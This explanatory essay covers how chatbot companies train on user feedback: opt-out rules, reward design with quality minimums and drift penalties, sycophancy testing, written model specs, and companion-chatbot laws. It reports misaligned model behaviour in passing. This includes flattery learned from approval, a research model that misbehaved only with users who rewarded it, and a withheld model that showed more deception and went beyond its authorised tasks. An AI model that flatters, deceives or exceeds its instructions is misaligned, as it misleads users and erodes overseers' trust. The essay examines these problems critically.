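The table compares four chatbots' rules for personal accounts. It draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* of October 2026, Anthropic's help pages, and a page from xAI (2025).

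| Chatbot | When the company may train on chats | What happens if someone opts out but rates an answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| Claude | If the user's setting allows it | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Gemini | While "Keep activity" is on | Google may use the rating and the last 24 hours of chats |
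| Grok | Unless the user opts out | xAI may train on the feedback |

Microsoft also lets Copilot users opt out. Meta gave people less choice, at least in 2024. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out, though others could delete their chats with Meta AI. People who use Grok without logging in can't opt out either, except in places such as the EU and the UK. X warns that opting out doesn't stop a deployed Grok model from learning through normal use of X's features.

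Under the exception for ratings in the table, rating one answer may allow a company to train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out. Suppose a woman who has opted out spends an hour asking about her miscarriage, and taps the thumbs-down because one answer gets a date wrong. She probably thinks she has told the company only that the answer was bad. The company could ask at that moment whether she wants to share the conversation or just the rating.

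Opting out can also mean losing features. Gemini users who turn off "Keep activity" currently lose the app's connection to Google Workspace, which includes their email and documents. And opting out may come too late for past chats. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that these remain in models the company has already trained and in any training already under way.

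Defenders of these arrangements can say that users get a cheap or free product, that their data improve it for everyone, and that those who object can usually opt out. This is persuasive for some uses, since few people would mind a company using their data to learn that its chatbot breaks spreadsheets. Asking everyone to opt in would also produce a smaller and probably less typical group, which would make the problem of missing people worse. But keeping a default setting is weak evidence of agreement, particularly from a child. Under European and British data protection law, Google doesn't treat it as agreement. It relies on its "legitimate interests" for most model improvement, and on consent only for certain features, such as the use of voice recordings.

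A voter has to know that she is voting, and roughly on what. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email isn't voting for shorter answers everywhere, and a company that trains on her request can't claim that she chose the result. Her behaviour can still be evidence of what people want. A council that sees a muddy track across a lawn learns where people want to walk, even though nobody was voting for a path. It may learn more that way than from a public consultation, because people who know that someone is counting may act for effect, as users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay did.

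When walkers wear a track across a lawn, the council must still decide whether to pave it and answer to the people who liked the lawn. A chatbot company that calls its training data "what users want" presents its own decision about what to train on as its users' decision. The liberal case for deferring to users is that people know their own lives and should run them. That argument applies to choices people knew they were making, and gives a company much less authority to train on behaviour it merely observed.

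## Rules for using user behaviour in training

A company can't let its users make its training decisions, so it needs rules for how it uses their behaviour in training. Developers and researchers have defended four main positions, which differ in how much human judgement comes between a user's reaction and the training reward.

### Four positions

One option is to train directly on users' reactions and let the model keep learning after its release. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* argues for this, and Cursor comes close with Composer, the programming model it updates every few hours. The best reason to do this is speed. When a tax office redesigns a form, thousands of people may correct a chatbot's outdated advice within a day, long before anyone writes a new guideline for annotators. But the model learns just as quickly from a badly chosen signal, as Composer did when it learned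 to write broken commands.

Han and colleagues would use users' reactions as one reward among several, as OpenAI does. OpenAI defended ratings as often useful even when explaining why its April 2025 update flattered people, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The other rewards cover what users can't see. At Meta, predicted heart reactions tended to rise with helpfulness and fall with safety. Training for hearts still lowered helpfulness, and Han and colleagues think some loss is unavoidable because training effort is limited. They also found the effects hard to interpret, since users decide what a heart means and researchers have to guess. Somebody must also decide how much each reward counts, and outsiders seldom see those decisions.

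A more cautious company would use behaviour only to find faults and choose practice material. Anthropic's staff did this when they noticed that Claude gave in to people who pushed back about their relationships. Meta was less strict, using predicted reactions to rank candidate replies but keeping them out of reinforcement learning. The cautious approach lets a person review a complaint and decide that the model was right. But staff find only the faults they think to look for, and a problem that affects people writing in Hausa may go unnoticed for a long time if no reviewer can read the language.

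The last view is that only written principles should set goals. Usage can show where a model falls short of them, but it can't change what the model is supposed to do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the fullest case for writing goals down. When people can read how a model is meant to behave, they can tell a bug from a policy and argue with the policy. OpenAI also thinks more intelligent models will still need such a document, because being "helpful and safe" involves trade-offs between values that reasoning alone can't settle. One drawback is that the company's own staff write the principles. Principles can also go out of date, as prompts do. For example, OpenAI's Spec once told models to show their working on hard calculations, which they now learn to do through reinforcement learning.

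OpenAI doesn't fully hold this last position, because it publishes principles but also rewards models for winning approval. User feedback also changes the principles. Anyone at the company can propose an amendment, often in response to public complaints, and a group from several departments approves it. This is slower than training on the complaint, but it requires someone to write down the change and defend it.

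### A minimum before approval counts

If the company rewards approval, it can set a minimum quality score so that approval can't make up for a bad answer. Besides the frank and flattering replies to the novelist's opening chapter, there could be a third that is almost as frank as the first but kinder. With an equally weighted sum, each reply's reward is its quality plus its approval. With the minimum, approval counts only if quality is at least 0.7.

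| Reply | Quality | Approval | Weighted sum | With a minimum of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Frank but kind | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.60 |

The flattering reply has the highest total score, but ranking the replies by their lowest score puts it last and the kind, frank reply first. Approval still affects the outcome, but only by deciding between replies that are good enough. That seems appropriate, because the novelist is a better judge of what hurts than of what literary agents want.

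Han and colleagues proposed such a rule but didn't test it. They expect it would give a farewell credit for its heart when the user is leaving, but not when she has just said hello.

The rule depends heavily on an accurate quality score. If the reward model overrates the flattering reply by just 0.1, that reply reaches the minimum and gets the highest total, 1.60. Training would favour replies that benefit from such errors. It could also lower the quality of good replies towards the minimum, since a reply with 0.70 for quality and 0.90 for approval scores higher than all three in the table.

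Another problem is that a reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, which can differ from one prompt to the next. A fixed minimum score might therefore pass every reply on one subject and none on another. A company could instead require each reply to score at least as high as the previous model's reply to the same prompt.

### Limits on how far training goes

The kind of penalty that kept InstructGPT near its starting point can limit the influence of any reward. It grows with drift, meaning how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old one's:

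training score = reward − β × drift

A larger β holds the model closer to where it started. With the standard measure of drift, the average logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, the best possible result for any two replies is

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

Suppose the old model was equally likely to write the frank reply or the flattering one, and the company uses the weighted sum, which gives the flattering reply a reward 0.2 higher. The trained model will choose the flattering reply over the frank one 55% of the time if β is 1, and 88% of the time if β is 0.1. The reward is equally wrong in both cases, but it does much less damage when β is 1.

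The same limit also holds back improvements, and it protects users less than it seems to if the company measures drift from the latest release each time. After five updates with β at 1 and the same faulty reward, the odds of flattery have grown by a factor of e, and the model chooses it 73% of the time. Measuring drift from a fixed older model would prevent this, but that model becomes a worse reference as abilities improve.

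### Asking again later

The man who was behind with his rent gave a heart to the reply that wished him good night. If the company had asked him a week later, after he had missed the deadline for the hardship fund, he would probably have preferred the brusque reply that mentioned the fund. A company could send a few users an answer they had received earlier and ask how it turned out, then train a reward model to predict these later ratings. It could then use the predictions in training without waiting a week for every reply.

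Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users stay, are much harder to model than heart reactions because they depend less on any particular reply. As with ordinary ratings, the people who answer may not be typical users.

Waiting doesn't help when the answer has changed what the user believes, as with Bob and his conspiracy theories. Giving raters more information may work better. Before a user rates a model's praise for her business plan, the company could show her the praise the same model gave to a café selling soggy cereal. These ratings cost more to collect than a thumbs-up, so they are probably best saved for checking whether thumbs-ups still identify good answers.

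### Testing for flattery and blocking a release

A simple test for sycophancy changes only who the user claims to be. Testers might submit the same short story twice, first as the user's own work and then as a stranger's. If the model gives it 8 out of 10 the first time and 6 the second, the two extra points are flattery. Testers can also state a false belief to see whether the model agrees, or object to a correct answer to see whether the model changes it.

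OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Such tests would probably catch a model that flatters everyone, but they are much less likely to catch one like the model Williams and colleagues trained, which misbehaved only with the 2% of users who rewarded it. To catch a model like that, testers would have to know what makes users susceptible and play the part of such users.

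A test protects users only if a bad result can stop a release. In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability, personality and hallucination (making things up) as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on imprecise measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a major model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

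Deception was on the 2025 list, and OpenAI gave up a planned release because of it, so it kept that part of its promise, but the part about A/B tests is still unproven. OpenAI made the promise after releasing an update that users liked and its own testers didn't, whereas the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra don't mention users having tried it. Business customers also have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to give up the release. Stronger evidence would be OpenAI holding back a model because testers thought something was off, even though it had raised both ratings and return visits.

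### What the written standards say about users' wishes

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company dropped most of its detailed style rules and that style should now adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a firmer default. Users can ask for a one-sided argument, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would enjoy it. OpenAI had given its reason in March, saying that tone can follow hints but a change in truthfulness or objectivity should need an explicit instruction, so that people can see it happen.

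This is close to the division the liberal case for trusting users supports, between what people can judge for themselves and what they can't.

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a request made in one situation doesn't count as a lasting preference under the new Spec unless the user says so, and a preference inferred from past behaviour never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If the novelist forbids flattery in her settings and then gives a thumbs-up to "luminous", the model should therefore still follow her setting.

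OpenAI also tries to avoid both simply pleasing users and overruling them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities, and that one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model should consider how the user might react to relevant facts or a chance to think. If a user dictates a furious email, the model can point out that she might regret sending it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as her decision.

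That is a sensible answer to the problem that nobody can observe Harsanyi's true preferences. The model helps the user work out her considered preference instead of acting on a guess about it. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. He also objects to OpenAI's treating "love humanity" as style guidance that it could drop.

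In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to assume that users have a weak preference for truth, kindness, self-actualisation and the flourishing of humanity, unless there was evidence to the contrary. This assumed preference could never override an instruction. Learning from clicks relies on similar assumptions, but the Spec's were written down, so readers could dispute them.

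Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. It describes reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. When a person depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person's other sources of support.

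Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. OpenAI describes a similar commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Both standards are better than a target for hours of use, but they leave the company to judge which hours are good for people. For example, if a shy man prefers his chatbot to his friends and says he endorses that preference, the company has to decide whether to believe him.

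The two documents describe how a model should behave, but neither specifies how much a thumbs-up should count in training. OpenAI says it deliberately leaves the training recipe out of the Spec because methods change. Readers can check ChatGPT's answers against the Spec, but they can't check whether the training rewards favour those answers. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. In tests that OpenAI released with its March post, the later GPT-5 models had percentage compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s. The tests use only a few examples for each part of the Spec, so they don't measure how often the models fail to follow it in everyday conversations.

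### Asking the public

A company can reduce its control over the principles by asking other people about them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. Participants ranked four possible answers to prompts on contested subjects, and OpenAI compared their rankings with what the Model Spec would favour.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80% agreement with the Spec. The participants came from more than 50 countries and varied in age, gender, education and use of AI. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some, including changes to its guidelines on political content, and deferred others. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also released the responses for other researchers to analyse.

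Unlike most people whose chats become training data, these participants knew they were giving an opinion on how a model should treat people in general. They were also judging answers to other people's questions, so they had less of a stake in believing flattery than a user rating praise for her own novel would.

An average agreement rate of 80% could hide a group that disagrees with the Spec much more often, perhaps on religion or on what a chatbot should tell a teenager. OpenAI also chose the prompts and decided which proposals to accept, so the survey was closer to a consultation than a vote. Participants would have more influence if the company agreed in advance to adopt any change that a large majority of them supported, or to publish its reasons for refusing.

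### Measuring distress in ChatGPT

Usage data can also help set a goal that users' approval would never have produced. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment. OpenAI first defined these problems and looked for them in real conversations. More than 170 mental health clinicians helped, including by writing and reviewing model answers. OpenAI then retrained GPT-5 and tested the old and new versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each problem.

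| Sign | Share of weekly users | Acceptable replies, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people and 0.07% was about 560,000. OpenAI estimated that, in ordinary use, the update cut unacceptable replies by about 65% for the first two problems and 80% for the third.

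OpenAI's own software graded the results in the table, using the company's definitions. In a separate comparison with GPT-4o, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, depending on the problem. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so what counts as a good reply is partly a matter of professional opinion. The test conversations were also chosen to be hard, so the 27% doesn't mean that GPT-5 had been failing nearly three-quarters of people with psychosis.

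OpenAI used the data to measure attachment, which it counted as a problem when someone seemed devoted to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Training the model to win approval or return visits would probably have counted many of these people as successes. OpenAI's staff instead used the same conversations to decide what the model should stop encouraging. The company also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for later models.

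OpenAI may have lost some approval because of the change, given what Turley told staff that month about the safer version. If the company had decided based on approval, it might have reversed the improvement.

### Laws on companion chatbots

OpenAI set this goal voluntarily and could drop it, but some American states now require a few protections by law. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not those used only for customer service.

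Operators must tell people that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for the child. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Starting in July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

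An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. A company can therefore obey the law while training its model to prolong conversations, as long as it interrupts children every three hours.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, is similar. It requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly, adults as well as children, that the companion isn't human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

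California came closer to regulating the training goal with AB 1064, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. It would have barred companies from offering children a chatbot that could foreseeably put validating them ahead of the facts or their safety, or put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails. Governor Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on children using these products.

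His worry was reasonable, since almost any chatbot could foreseeably flatter a child at some point. A narrower law could forbid companies to use children's session lengths or return visits as a reward in training. Such a law would be harder to enforce than SB 243, because an inspector can check for a three-hour reminder by using the app but would need the company's training records to see what it had rewarded.
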